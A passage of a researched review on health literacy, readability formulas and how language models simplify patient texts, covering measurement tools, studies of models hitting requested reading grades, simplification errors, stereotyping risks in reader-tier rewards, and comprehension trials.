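# Adapting language-model text to a reader's health literacy: benefits, errors and stereotyping

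## What is health literacy, and how is it measured?

Health literacy is a person's ability to find, understand and use health information. Patients draw on it when they read a prescription label, fill in a hospital form or decide whether a symptom needs a doctor. Much of the written material they receive is too hard for many of them, so health services have long tried to write in plain language, meaning wording and layout that readers can understand and use on first reading. With language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, anyone can now paste in a leaflet and request a version for a ten-year-old. Some models also change their answers without being asked when a user sounds less educated. Whether these changes help or harm readers depends partly on what health literacy is and whether anyone can measure it well enough to act on the result.

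According to the Nordic Welfare Centre's *Health literacy*, researchers in the United States and Canada introduced the term in the 1970s and at first used it mainly for understanding information about healthcare. It now usually covers judging and acting on information as well. In 1998 the World Health Organization described health literacy as a set of "cognitive and social skills"; in 2021 it added that organisations and available resources affect what people can do with their knowledge. On this view, a patient may understand one hospital's letters but not another's, partly because of how the letters are written.

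Don Nutbeam, a public health professor at the University of Sydney, divided health literacy skills into three levels in 2000, and his model was the field's most used for many years. *Understanding and Responding to Health Literacy as a Social Determinant of Health* (Nutbeam and Lloyd, 2021) restates the levels. Functional health literacy, the level that easier wording mostly helps, is enough skill to obtain relevant information and apply it to a prescribed task, such as taking a medicine correctly. People with interactive health literacy can also draw meaning from different kinds of communication, apply it when circumstances change, and talk with others to reach a decision. Critical health literacy is the ability to analyse information from many sources, including information about the social and economic causes of illness, and to use it to gain more control over one's life, sometimes by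 organising with other people. Gould, a presenter at a 2021 workshop of the National Academies, the US science advisory body, used safe sex as an example. Knowing the facts is functional, while being able to talk about safe sex and make one's own decisions is interactive. Members of a community with a high rate of sexually transmitted infections use critical health literacy when they work out what to do about it.

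### Intelligence, schooling, language and circumstance

Health literacy overlaps with intelligence, but there is modest evidence that it also includes something separate. In *Low health literacy predicts decline in physical function among older adults*, Smith, O'Conor and colleagues (2015) tested the health literacy of 529 people in Chicago aged 55 to 74 and gave them sixteen tests of cognitive ability. About three years later, they checked whose physical function had declined. On one health literacy test, people with marginal scores had 2.62 times the odds of a meaningful decline compared with people with adequate scores, after adjustment for age, education, illness and habits. Adjusting for reasoning, memory and processing speed as well lowered this figure only to 2.32. For the lowest scorers, it fell from 2.57 to 2.01 and was no longer statistically significant. With two other health literacy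 tests, the link disappeared even before adjustment for cognitive ability.

Schooling is an even less reliable guide to health literacy. In the same cohort of 529 people, 301 had a college degree and 255 scored below adequate, so at least 27 people with degrees must have scored below adequate. In Germany, Schaeffer, Griese and colleagues (2025) found in *Health Literacy in Times of Societal Uncertainty* that 71.1% of people with little education had low health literacy, which means more than a quarter did not. One likely reason for the mismatch, mentioned in *Health literacy and health communication*, is that healthcare texts are often more complex than everyday ones.

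People who are fluent in the local language can also have limited health literacy. For *Health literacy among migrants in Germany*, Berens, Klinger and colleagues (2022) interviewed about 1,000 people with roots in Turkey or the former Soviet Union, who could answer in German, Turkish or Russian. More than half had limited health literacy. A survey of the general population the previous winter, using the same questionnaire, found a share of 58.8%. The migrants did not do much better than the general population even though they could choose their language, which suggests that language is not the main obstacle.

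A person's health literacy also varies by topic. Schaeffer and colleagues classed 43.9% of their 2,648 respondents as low on tasks about healthcare, 64.5% on tasks about staying healthy in general, and 82.0% on tasks about finding their way through the health system. The same people answered all the questions, so more than a third of them must have been adequate on healthcare but low on navigation. A single label for such a person would be wrong for one of those two topics.

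Stress can also affect health literacy, though the evidence for this is thinner. Hadden and Kripalani (2019), in *Health Literacy 2.0*, point out that a patient who normally has no trouble may struggle after the shock of a new diagnosis, or with a rare or complicated illness. Nutbeam and Lloyd give the examples of an unfamiliar hospital and an intimidating doctor, and Byrne, Whitaker and Black (2021), in *How doctors make themselves understood in primary care consultations*, add that health literacy changes over time and with emotion. These claims are plausible, but none of these authors tested the same patients when calm and when frightened, so they give no size for the effect. When Tsai, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Health literacy competency requirements for health professionals*, had 20 Taiwanese experts vote on what health workers must know, the panel dropped the statement about stress.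 It kept the statements about context and about years of schooling being an inadequate marker of health literacy. The experts were voting on what to teach, so their decision doesn't show that stress has no effect.

### What the tests measure

There are more than 200 tools for measuring health literacy, according to The Week's *Nearly one in four adults lacks basic health literacy* (2026), and much of the research uses only a handful of them.

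The Rapid Estimate of Adult Literacy in Medicine (REALM) is a list of 66 health-related words in order of increasing difficulty. The patient reads them aloud and earns a point for each correct pronunciation. A score of 44 or below counts as low and 61 or above as adequate. The systematic review *Exploring the health literacy status of people with hearing impairment* equates an adequate score with a ninth-grade reading level or above. REALM tests word recognition, but a patient can pronounce a word correctly without knowing what it means. The Test of Functional Health Literacy in Adults (TOFHLA) comes closer to measuring comprehension. It has 50 gaps in running text, each with four words to choose from, and 17 numeracy questions about things like appointment slips and prescription labels.

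In the Newest Vital Sign test, an interviewer shows the patient an ice cream nutrition label and asks six questions about it, such as how many calories are in the whole container and whether someone with a peanut allergy could safely eat the ice cream. Four or more correct answers indicate adequate literacy, and a patient with none or one correct probably has limited literacy. Several questions require arithmetic, so the test measures numeracy at least as much as reading.

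Clinics seldom have time even for that, so many use screening questions instead, such as "How sure are you of yourself when you fill out medical forms?" Hadden and Kripalani describe two US health systems that put such questions in the electronic record. One system asks three questions and the other asks one, and screening usually takes less than a minute. By 2019 the two systems had recorded answers from more than 615,000 patients. The answers measure confidence and may be a poor guide to any one patient's health literacy.

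Population surveys in Europe also rely on self-report. The European Health Literacy Survey questionnaire, HLS-EU-Q47, lists 47 tasks that involve finding, understanding, judging or applying information, such as finding information on the symptoms of an illness. Respondents rate each task from very easy to very difficult. A low score can therefore reflect a confusing health system as well as poor reading skills. This fits the newer definitions of health literacy but makes the score hard to use as a measure of a person's reading skill.

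Almost all of this measurement concerns Nutbeam's functional level. *A Scoping Review of Health Literacy Measurement in U.S. Interventions* found mostly tests of reading and number skills, and few measures of critical health literacy, in the 71 US studies that reported measuring health literacy.

### Why the share of "low" readers varies so much

Smith and colleagues gave all three of the main skill tests to the same 529 people. The Newest Vital Sign put 25.5% of them in the lowest category, TOFHLA 9.4% and REALM 6.6%. The nearly fourfold gap comes from differences between the tests. Pronouncing words such as "anaemia", as people do in REALM, is easier than working out the calories in a tub of ice cream, as they do in the Newest Vital Sign. The scores still agree to some extent. *Measuring Nutrition and Food Literacy in Adults*, a review of measurement tools, gives a correlation of 0.47 between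 the Newest Vital Sign and REALM and about 0.6 between the Newest Vital Sign and TOFHLA. A correlation of 1 would mean that two tests rank everybody in the same order.

What people can do matches what they report less closely. Moriishi, Takano and colleagues (2026) gave 16,097 Japanese adults five skill tests and the European self-report questionnaire in *Examining the Factor Structure of Objective Health Literacy and Numeracy Scales*. The skill tests split into medical vocabulary, numeracy and the ability to combine information into a judgement, and these correlated with self-report at only 0.14 to 0.45. Even at 0.45, one measure accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in the other. In Korea's first national assessment, from 2023, about six in ten adults had adequate health literacy by their own account, but *Health literacy in Korea* reports an agreement rate of just 68.9% between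 a good self-rating and a correct answer to a knowledge question.

The share of people counted as having low health literacy also depends on the cutoff. *Multimorbidity prevalence and patterns and their associations with health literacy*, a study of people with chronic kidney disease, used three screening questions worth up to five points each and counted a score of 12 or below as low. A patient who picks the second-best answer every time scores 12. The researchers justify this cutoff partly because it yields percentages like those in large Dutch surveys. That is reasonable, but it means the cutoff was chosen partly to produce an expected percentage. In the German survey, "low" includes everyone who found more than about a third of the tasks difficult.

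Schaeffer and colleagues interviewed adults in Germany in person between October 2024 and January 2025 and found that 55.7% had low health literacy. In *Generic health literacy of adults in Germany*, Jordan and Löbl (2026) found a share of about 81% in a 2024 panel of 26,817 people, using a 12-question version of the questionnaire. The two surveys differed in both sampling and number of questions, so the 25-point gap can't be attributed to either one. According to *How Does Health Literacy Modify Indicators of Health Behaviour and of Health?*, the share across eight European countries in 2011 was about half, ranging from 29% in the Netherlands to 62% in Bulgaria. A successor survey, M-POHL's *HLS24*, covers 22 countries, and its data collection is planned to end in June 2026.

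The often-repeated figure that 36% of US adults have basic or below-basic health literacy comes from a 2003 assessment, reported by Kutner, Greenberg and colleagues in *The Health Literacy of America's Adults* (2006). *Sociodemographic disparities in health literacy among American adults* reports that over 60% of 2,829 adults scored below adequate on the Newest Vital Sign in a 2022 online survey. HealthDay's *Limited health literacy common in middle aged primary care patients* (2026) reported lower rates among 942 middle-aged primary care patients in Chicago, with health literacy low in 13.2% and marginal in 19.3%.

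According to the research group Economist Impact, cited in The Week, nearly one in four adults across 40 countries have low health literacy. The German figure of 55.7% combines two categories, "problematic" and "inadequate". The inadequate group alone is 27.1%, which is much closer to the Economist Impact figure.

### Readability formulas

All of those tests measure people. A readability formula measures a text, by turning sentence length and word length into a school grade without looking at meaning. The best known is the Flesch-Kincaid grade level:

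grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

A patient might be told before surgery, "Discontinue anticoagulant medication prior to your procedure." This sentence has 7 words and 21 syllables, or 3 syllables per word, so the Flesch-Kincaid formula gives it a grade level of (0.39 × 7) + (11.8 × 3) − 15.59 = 22.5. American schooling ends at grade 12, so the score makes no sense as a literal grade, but it is a sign that the sentence is hard to read. Two simpler versions score much lower.

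| Sentence | Words | Syllables | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discontinue anticoagulant medication prior to your procedure. | 7 | 21 | 22.5 |
| Stop taking your blood thinner before the operation. | 8 | 14 | 8.2 |
| Stop your pills before you come in. | 7 | 8 | 0.6 |

Going from 22.5 to 8.2 is a clear gain, since "blood thinner" means the same as "anticoagulant medication" and more people know it. The drop to 0.6 comes at a price. The patient no longer knows which pills to stop, and one who also takes tablets for blood pressure or epilepsy might stop those. The formula has no term for meaning, so a missing fact leaves no trace in the score. Neither does a false one: "Take your pills before you come in" also scores 0.6. Restoring the fact costs very little, as "Stop your blood thinner pills before you come in" scores 2.3. (None of these sentences gives the number of days, which the patient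 also needs, and the formula is equally blind to that.)

The formulas also give different grade levels for the same text. Will, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing the Readability of Online Patient Education Materials Using Large Language Models*, scored 20 pages from the American Heart Association's website. The average grade level was 9.1 by Flesch-Kincaid, and 11.3 and 11.7 by two other common formulas. A writer can therefore bring a text's score much closer to the sixth-grade limit that the US National Institutes of Health recommends just by choosing a different formula.

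### Simpler wording and less content

Simplification means rewriting a text to make it easier to read, either by changing the words or by removing facts. Both can lower its grade score. Will and colleagues had three models from mid-2024, now several generations old, rewrite 60 web pages about heart disease, cancer and stroke at a fifth-grade level. Claude's rewrites cut the heart pages from an average of 663 words to 244, the cancer pages from 954 to 248 and the stroke pages from 411 to 231. (The paper reports identical word counts and standard deviations for ChatGPT and Gemini on all three sites, which looks like a copying error.) The average rewrite was nearly the same length for each topic, so the longest pages lost the most. A shorter text can keep all the facts, but that seems unlikely when it loses three quarters of its length.

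The team checked accuracy and found only four errors in 180 rewrites. They defined errors as changes of meaning, so a rewrite that left something out could still pass. In one of the four errors, Claude wrote that papillomas, small growths in the milk ducts of the breast, "won't hurt you", although the original page mentioned that they can be painful. In another rewrite, Claude changed advice to practise bathroom transfers with "your therapist" to "your helper". Both changes make the text easier to read but leave the patient worse informed.

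Using a text score to represent a kind of reader causes further confusion. Song, Anik and colleagues (2025), in *Speaking at the Right Level*, trained models to answer health misinformation for audiences of low, medium and high health literacy. These are literacy tiers, categories that a system assigns to users to decide which version of a text each one gets. They matched the tiers to Nutbeam's functional, interactive and critical levels and gave each a band on the Flesch reading-ease scale, where higher numbers mean easier text (80 to 100 for low, 60 to 79 for medium and below 60 for high). They concede that the score captures only functional health literacy, and they add ratings from language models that play the part of readers. The mapping is still odd, because people with critical health literacy are good at weighing sources and arguments, which doesn't mean they need longer words.

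### Tailoring, targeting and the two universal policies

Tailoring adapts a message to one person using information about them. For example, a pharmacist who knows a patient's drug and surgery date can include both in the instructions. Targeting adapts a message to a group and gives everyone in it the same version, such as one leaflet for all patients over 65. A chatbot that assigns a user to a "low" health literacy tier and sends that tier's text is targeting, even if its maker calls the text personalized.

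Universal precautions is the policy of communicating plainly with every patient, without first judging who needs it. In 2010, US health researchers turned it into a toolkit, which includes asking patients to explain instructions back in their own words. Universal tailoring is the policy of matching the complexity of language to each patient's health literacy, so a retired nurse would get a more technical explanation than a neighbour with no medical training. Researchers dispute which policy serves patients better.

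## How do language models adapt text to a reading level?

A language model may write at a particular reading level because someone requested it, or because the model adjusts, unasked, to what a user's messages suggest about that user. A patient might request an explanation a ten-year-old could follow, or a hospital might specify "sixth grade" in its chatbot's hidden instructions. Developers can also train a model to follow such requests. Anyone can check whether the text matches a requested level, but an unrequested adjustment has no target to check against, and the user may never find out about it.

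### Requesting a level in the prompt

The simplest method is to add a sentence to the prompt, such as "Write this at a sixth-grade reading level." Models learn from a lot of text written for schoolchildren or labelled by grade, and the added sentence makes similar wording more likely. The result can be well above or below the requested grade because the model doesn't calculate a Flesch-Kincaid score as it writes.

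Asking for a lower reading level makes a big difference. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Adherence to Targeted 5th-Grade Readability Standards*, Shafau, Wahl and colleagues (2026) put 12 questions about diabetes, cancer and heart disease to ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini. Without instructions about reading level, the models' answers averaged between grade 11.5 and grade 12.0. When the researchers requested fifth grade, the averages fell to between 5.3 and 7.7. *Comparing the Readability and Content Quality of Online Patient Education Materials* reports a similar drop for ChatGPT's texts on breast surgery, from a median of 10.0 to 5.8 after a request to simplify.

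Developers can also have a program score each draft and send it back to the model if it is too hard. Kafle, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Medical Knowledge Simplification for Patients in the Era of LLMs*, built a diabetes tool called MediClear this way, using OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. The tool looks up passages from trusted diabetes sources and has the model reword them, with up to three attempts to reach grade 6 or below. The prompt contains the Flesch-Kincaid formula, along with limits of 14 words per sentence and 1.5 syllables per word. A text right at those two limits would score (0.39 × 14) + (11.8 × 1.5) − 15.59 = 7.6, above the grade 6 target. A third rule requires at least 70% of the words to have one syllable. If the other 30% have two syllables, the average is 1.3 syllables per word and the score drops to 5.2.

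The tool met its target on 29 of 30 general questions. In two further sets of 10 questions each, only 2 of the 20 answers needed a second attempt, so the detailed prompt was usually enough on its own. The target sets a maximum score but no minimum, so the average answer, which scored 4.3, and the simplest, which scored 1.4, both count as successes. The prompt also lists shorter words to use, and some of them change the meaning, such as "stop" for "prevent" and "harm" for "complication". Someone who reads about how to stop low blood sugar may think the advice is for an episode already under way.

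### Training a model on grade levels

Instruction tuning is extra training on examples that pair an instruction with a suitable answer. In *MedReadCtrl*, Tran, Yao and colleagues (2025) used it to teach Llama 3, an open model from Meta, to write at a school grade named in the instruction. The training tasks were simplifying a text, paraphrasing it and writing a sentence that follows logically from it. The researchers then requested every grade from 1 to 12 and measured how far the output's grade, averaged over four readability formulas, was from the one requested.

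Before tuning, Llama 3 wrote at much the same level whatever grade the prompt requested. After tuning, it missed the requested grade by an average of 2.0 grades on medical texts, against 2.4 for GPT-4, which had no such training. GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 also did worse than the tuned model. The advantage over GPT-4 is statistically significant, but about a third of a grade is probably too little for a reader to notice. Tuning mainly made a small model about as accurate as a much larger one.

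Experts who compared the outputs preferred the tuned model's text 71.7% of the time and GPT-4's 23.3%. The gap in their ratings was widest at grade 2, where the tuned model did better, and narrowest at grade 11. On all three medical datasets, the experts rated both models' grade 2 texts as less accurate than their grade 11 texts.

### Training with a readability reward

In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to the same prompt, a program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring kinds of answer more likely. If the score is a readability formula, the model learns to write whatever satisfies the formula. *REPQA* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested a reward that fell as the reading grade moved away from 6 in either direction and as the share of medical terms rose, and that penalized trivial answers. The strongest version cut grade levels by 41% on average.

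A second model checked the content by answering multiple-choice questions with the generated answer as its reference. For Llama 3.1, a small model, accuracy on questions asking for advice fell from 72.3% to 64.8% after training. Another small model, Qwen2.5, did better on those questions after training than with a prompt alone. Where accuracy fell, the cause was often over-simplification. For example, one answer about cholesterol drugs named only statins and lumped the other types together.

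Song and colleagues built a two-step system that answers health misinformation, mostly about COVID-19. Its three literacy tiers (low, medium and high) correspond to bands on the Flesch reading-ease scale. They also added a judgement about readers to the reward.

The system first looks up evidence and keeps only what falls within the reading-ease band for the user's tier. The researchers scored every document in their collection for reading ease, including research papers, government fact sheets and a COVID-19 activity book from a children's hospital. Compared with users in the high tier, users in the low tier may therefore get different facts as well as easier wording, and some of those facts may come from material for children.

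Next, the model writes an answer from the evidence, following instructions for the tier. During training it writes four answers to each post, and each one earns a reward:

reward = 0.5 × readability + 0.5 × preference

The readability half depends on the answer's reading-ease score F and on the band's lower and upper edges, L and R:

readability = σ((F − L)/s) − σ((F − R)/s)

Here σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, and s sets how sharply the reward drops at the edges of the band, L and R. For the low tier, L is 80 and R is 100. If s were 2, an answer scoring 90 would get a reward of 0.99, one scoring 80 would get 0.5 and one scoring 70 would get 0.01. The reward is highest in the middle of the band, but an answer scoring 85 would still get 0.92, so the model has some freedom within the band.

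The preference half comes from GPT-4o-mini, which plays a reader from the tier and rates the answer from 1 to 5. Song and colleagues used a model because recruiting real readers at every level is expensive. Their prompt for the low tier describes someone who may struggle with medication labels and appointment slips, and gives the lowest mark to an answer that is "very difficult to understand" and does little to correct the misinformation. For the high tier, the lowest mark goes to an answer that is "oversimplified or incomplete".

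The researchers decided in advance what each kind of reader wants. The low-tier instructions do reward an answer that fully corrects the false claim, but only the high-tier instructions reward nuance and depth. This scheme doesn't account for a person who reads slowly but wants to know how certain the evidence is. The model playing the reader may also add beliefs about people with low literacy that it picked up from its training data. Either way, the reward passes the belief on to the model in training, and nobody checks it against the person who eventually reads the answer. The system can therefore learn stereotypes even if its makers only meant to help.

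Some of the results also follow from the setup. With ratings converted to a scale from 0 to 1, the imitated high-literacy reader gave the trained model's low-tier answers an average of 0.61 and its high-tier answers 0.75. Song and colleagues had told this reader to mark down oversimplified text, yet they take such gaps as evidence that matching works. The ratings of the high-tier answers also had a variance of 0.00, so practically every answer got the same score, which gives the model little to learn from in training.

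The researchers compared the imitated readers with six real people, two per tier. The real people's ratings of 50 sets of answers correlated with the model's at 0.61 to 0.68, depending on the tier. This gives the method some support, but none of the six was over 35, and two people can't show what readers with low health literacy want in general.

Whether the training improved control over reading level depended on the model. For the larger of two Llama models, the average distance from the target band fell from 2.7 points to 0.9 on the 100-point scale. For Qwen2.5, the distance rose from 1.7 to 2.1, although the paper describes the trained version as the best on every measure. Nearly every version hit the high band, which is an easy target because it covers 0 to 59 and models tend to write in that range anyway.

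### How often models reach the requested level

Cohen, Tailor and colleagues (2026), in *Ability of Large Language Models to Answer Patients’ Questions*, asked three models from January 2025 for leaflets on ten rare eye diseases at a seventh-grade reading level. Averaged over four readability formulas, the leaflets scored at grade 10.3 for ChatGPT o1, 7.9 for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 10.8 for Microsoft Copilot. Without that request, all three wrote at about grade 15. Gemini's leaflets scored 6.3 on the Flesch-Kincaid formula, so whether they met the target depends on the formula used.

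When Qiu and colleagues gave 25 models a target of grade 6 on 533 common health questions, ten of the twelve commercial models wrote text that was too simple in every category of question.

| Study | Model | Requested grade | Average Flesch-Kincaid grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shafau and colleagues | ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini | 5 | 5.3 to 7.7 |
| Cohen and colleagues | ChatGPT o1 | 7 | 9.1 |
| Cohen and colleagues | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 7 | 6.3 |
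| Cohen and colleagues | Copilot (January 2025) | 7 | 9.7 |
| Qiu and colleagues | o4-mini | 6 | 3.1 to 4.7 |
| Qiu and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5.9 to 6.8 |
| Qiu and colleagues | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6 | 7.7 to 9.4 |
| Kafle and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini with checks | 6 or below | 4.3 |

The studies probably disagree partly because they set different tasks. Qiu and colleagues also told the models to avoid medical terms altogether, which makes words shorter. Leaflets on rare diseases can hardly avoid such terms, and the name "Leber congenital amaurosis" has ten syllables in three words. Models also seem poor at recognizing grade levels. When Qiu and colleagues asked four open models to sort texts by school level, the models did best on middle-school texts and very poorly on high-school and college ones.

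Cohen and colleagues asked eye surgeons which of three leaflets, all requested at a seventh-grade reading level, they would give to patients. The surgeons chose ChatGPT's 82% of the time and Gemini's 13%, although Gemini's were much closer to that level.

*Automated Approaches of Text Simplification of Patient Education Materials*, a review of rewriting studies, reports how often models reached the grade level requested in the prompt. GPT-4 succeeded in 2 of 7 attempts at fifth grade, 8 of 12 at sixth and 2 of 6 at eighth. This odd pattern is probably due to the small numbers. Gemini models reached the target 83% of the time and Claude models 75%, compared with 20% for Bard, Google's earlier chatbot.

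Most of this testing is in English, but in mid-2024 four chatbots rewrote 60 German online health texts. The prompt asked for simple language without naming a grade. The originals averaged 11.2 on a German formula whose scores roughly match school years. Copilot lowered the average to 9.0 and ChatGPT-4o only to 10.6, while Le Chat's versions were slightly harder than the originals. None of the four averages reached the eighth-grade level the researchers hoped for.

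Language models match a reading level less precisely when the prompt names an audience instead of a grade. In *Evaluation of Generative Language Models in Personalizing Medical Information* (2024), now mainly of historical interest, GPT-4 received the education level of an imaginary patient. It wrote at grade 6.3 for a sixth-grade education, 6.7 for eighth grade, 11.1 for high school and 17.0 for a bachelor's degree, so it had in effect three levels. *ELI-Why* (2025) found that explanations for elementary, high-school and graduate readers often overlapped in grade level, even though those for more educated readers were longer and used more complex words.

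Newer models have been tested this way, but on science questions rather than health. Panigrahi and August (2026), in *Explain Like I'm 5 or Whatever I Choose*, had GPT-5.1, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 answer 98 questions at five levels each, from college student to senior researcher. Claude did best on jargon, but it raised the share of unfamiliar words at every step for only 46% of the questions. It added facts at every step for 33%. The models were far more reliable at making each successive version longer. The gap between a postdoctoral researcher and a senior one is small, but the models were still inconsistent when the levels ranged from a child to an expert.

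On health questions, researchers have mainly tested what newer models write by default. *Mapping the Reliability-Readability Gap in the Education of Patients*, which covers an eye disease common in old age, reports average Flesch-Kincaid grades from 10.0 for DeepSeek-v3.2 to 15.4 for Qwen3-Max, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 11.7 and ChatGPT-5.1 at 12.5. Gemini 3 Pro, ChatGPT 5.2 and Grok 4.1 also wrote above a sixth-grade level in *Benchmarking public large language model responses to patient-facing varicose veins questions*, and *ChatGPT-5.4 in health education* puts that model's patient materials at grades 9 to 13. In *Can "AI" Be a Doctor?* (2026), GPT-5's answers to one set of medical questions averaged grade 16.9, harder to read than the physicians' own text.

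Newer models' text hasn't become easier to read by default. This fits older results in *Large Language Models for Generating Patient Education Materials* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review of 30 studies with data up to May 2025. Only 3 of 37 sets of materials reached a sixth-grade reading level, even when the reviewers counted each set's most favourable score. But default levels are poor evidence of how well a model would write at a sixth-grade level when asked. ChatGPT-5.4, the newest model in any of these studies, already has successors.

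### When nobody requests a level

A model can also change its reading level because of what it picks up about the user. In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, Fuentes and Mueller (2026) studied three small open models from 2024, two versions of Gemma 2 and one of Llama 3. They fed each model sentences typical of experts ("I've studied this topic in depth for years") and of beginners, and recorded the numbers it computed internally. The difference between the two averages gave a direction that represents expertise. Pushing a model's internal numbers along this direction made its answers to work-related questions harder to read, and pushing the other way made them easier. So the models hold something like an estimate of the user's expertise, and it affects how they write.

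The researchers then added a single personal detail to the questions, such as "I'm a woman" or "I'm low income", without asking for a change of style. Mentioning race or gender shifted the internal estimate in some models but had little effect on the reading level of the answers. Mentioning income changed the reading level in all three models. When the user also mentioned having a relevant job, the differences generally shrank.

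These users explicitly stated facts about themselves. Spelling, grammar and word choice could also affect the same estimate, but Fuentes and Mueller didn't test that, and their questions were about work, not health.

### Where the reader's level comes from

Every method of requesting a reading level needs a number or a label as its target. MedReadCtrl takes a grade from 1 to 12 and Song and colleagues' system takes a tier, but neither determines which grade or tier suits the person asking. A system can get the level from the reader's choice, a test, an inference from the reader's writing, or the average of a group.

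Readers can choose the reading level themselves, for example by typing "make this simpler" or moving a slider. They can change it from one topic to the next, which helps because a person's health literacy varies by topic. But they have to know the option exists, and those who pick an easy version can't see what it leaves out.

A test such as the Newest Vital Sign measures health literacy, although another test may put the same person in a different category. Testing also takes time, and few people with an urgent question would first complete six items about an ice cream nutrition label. Reusing a stored score saves time, but the score may not reflect how well the person can understand health information after a frightening diagnosis or on an unfamiliar topic.

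Inferring a reader's health literacy from their writing is an attractive method for chatbots because it takes no effort from the reader. But the reader usually can't see the inference, so they can't correct it. Someone who types with one thumb in a waiting room, or writes in a second language, may seem to know less than they do.

A system that uses a group average assigns the reader the typical level of people who share some trait, such as age or schooling. The 2024 test of GPT-4 did this by supplying only the imaginary patient's education. Schooling is a poor guide to health literacy, so a system that relied on it would give the difficult version to graduates who struggle with health texts. The imitated readers in Song and colleagues' training are also a kind of group average, which a model made up and six people checked.

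## Do readers understand more after a model simplifies a text?

A model's simplified text can match its target reading grade exactly without improving readers' understanding. Researchers have tested understanding by giving some people an original text and others a simplified one, then asking both groups the same questions. Simplification usually helps a lot when doctors or scientists wrote the original for each other, as with a hospital letter or a research article. It helps little or not at all when the original was already written for patients, or when the rewriting only shortened the words and sentences.

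Research on easier health materials began well before language models. In *Effectiveness and acceptability of interventions to improve readability of patient healthcare materials*, Dunnett, Holkham and colleagues (2025) reviewed 30 studies from the previous decade, mostly from the United States. Readers generally understood the easier versions better and preferred them. Few studies found a significant improvement in people's health or in whether they followed advice, and study quality was generally low. Some materials also had new layouts or pictures, so the review can't show how much of the gain came from the wording.

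### Changing only words and sentences

*The Readability Study* (Mac, Ayre and colleagues, 2024) tested the effect of wording almost in isolation. The study had 2,235 adults in Australia read online texts about sciatica and knee osteoarthritis in 2023, both at the same randomly assigned reading level (grade 8, 10, 12 or 14). The grades came from the SMOG index, a readability formula that counts words of three or more syllables. The researchers, not a model, rewrote the texts, working down from patient information at grade 14 by shortening sentences, replacing long words and turning some passages into bullet points. They kept the length, key messages and tone the same and added no pictures.

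Participants then answered 14 questions. The average score was 9.0 for the grade 8 texts, 9.1 for grade 10, 8.9 for grade 12 and 9.1 for grade 14. The trial was large enough to make this null result convincing. After adjustment for age, education and prior knowledge, the average score for the grade 14 texts could plausibly be anywhere from 0.35 points below to 0.19 points above the average for the grade 8 texts, a very small difference on a 14-point test.

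Participants seem to have read the texts, because their average score on eight questions rose from 3.3 beforehand to about 4.5 afterward, whichever version they read. The formula put the two versions six school grades apart, but readers found them about equally easy, rating the grade 8 version 5.8 out of 7 for ease and the grade 14 version 5.7.

The trial's simplified text was at grade 8, above the sixth-grade level recommended in the US, and an easier text might have made a difference. The participants were members of a survey panel and may not have cared much about sciatica. The original text, though at grade 14, was already written for patients. Mac and colleagues think the null result partly reflects what readability formulas leave out, such as whether the reader knows the words and whether the sentences connect.

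### Texts that professionals wrote for each other

The largest trial of a language model's rewriting comes from Google. *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load* (Guidroz, Ardila and colleagues, 2025) tested a simplifier built from Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small, fast model from 2024. The simplifier was designed to make texts easier while losing as little content as possible. One larger Gemini model rated each rewrite's readability, and another listed claims that were missing, changed or added. A model then revised the simplifier's prompt over 824 rounds to improve the combined score.

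The team tested the simplification on 4,563 people, using 31 short texts from six subject areas and excluding people who had studied the subject. Each text had two five-option multiple-choice questions. Readers of the original texts answered 44.3% of the questions correctly and readers of the simplified texts 48.2%, a gain of 3.9 points, or one more correct answer in every 26 questions. The gain was 14.6 points for biomedical research articles, or about one more correct answer in seven, compared with 5.5 points for finance, 3.8 for aerospace and computing and 3.5 for law. The biomedical figure comes from only five texts and ten questions, and the true gain for those texts could plausibly be anywhere from 8.7 to 20.6 points.

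The trial had six arms. Participants saw the original text, the simplified text or both, and answered the questions with or without the text in view. Hiding the text lowered scores by up to about 9 points, but the gain from simplification stayed at about 4 points. The paper shows results for the arms that saw both versions in a supplementary chart but doesn't discuss them. This is unfortunate because those arms come closest to testing a use that Guidroz and colleagues suggest, in which people could highlight a hard passage on a web page and get an easier version to read alongside it.

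The largest gain, 38 points, was on a question about what happens to the lungs in a disease that combines emphysema and fibrosis. In the original passage, the answer, "gas exchange is impaired", came at the end of a long sentence. The rewrite put it in its own short sentence, saying that the lungs can't exchange gases properly, and explained emphysema as damage to the air sacs and fibrosis as scarring. The passage grew from 90 words to 115, whereas Claude's fifth-grade rewrites of web pages about heart disease were far shorter than the originals.

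Hospital discharge notes are another good test, because doctors write them for other doctors and many patients now read them online. Kumar, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Cross-Sectional Study of GPT-4–Based Plain Language Translation of Clinical Notes*, recruited patients of Duke University's health system in North Carolina. Each patient read four discharge notes, on pneumonia, heart failure, stroke and a dangerous complication of diabetes. Two were originals, and two were versions GPT-4 wrote when asked for a detailed summary for a patient with low health literacy. After each note, patients answered four questions about why the person in the note was in hospital, what happened there, which medicines the person now takes and why they need a follow-up visit.

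Kumar and colleagues report that the average score rose from 1.9 out of 4 with the originals to 3.1 with GPT-4's versions, while the average reading time fell from 324 seconds to 158. The result is impressive, but the sample was skewed. According to 2 Minute Medicine, a physician-run news service, 1,039 people enrolled and only 553 finished. The people who dropped out were disproportionately Black and without a bachelor's degree. Everyone who finished read both kinds of note, so the drop-out doesn't undermine the comparison for them, but we don't know how the others would have done. The patients were also reading about strangers' illnesses rather than their own.

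A smaller study in Germany, *Impact of GPT-4–Generated Discharge Letters on Patients’ Medical Comprehension* (Holderried, Sonanini and colleagues, 2026), shows which facts readers pick up. The participants were 48 people trained to play patients in medical teaching. Each read a standard discharge letter for one illness and GPT-4's version of the same letter, in random order. They could scroll back to the letter and answered open questions in their own words. Two doctors then compared the answers with a list of facts a patient should know after leaving hospital, such as medication changes and warning signs.

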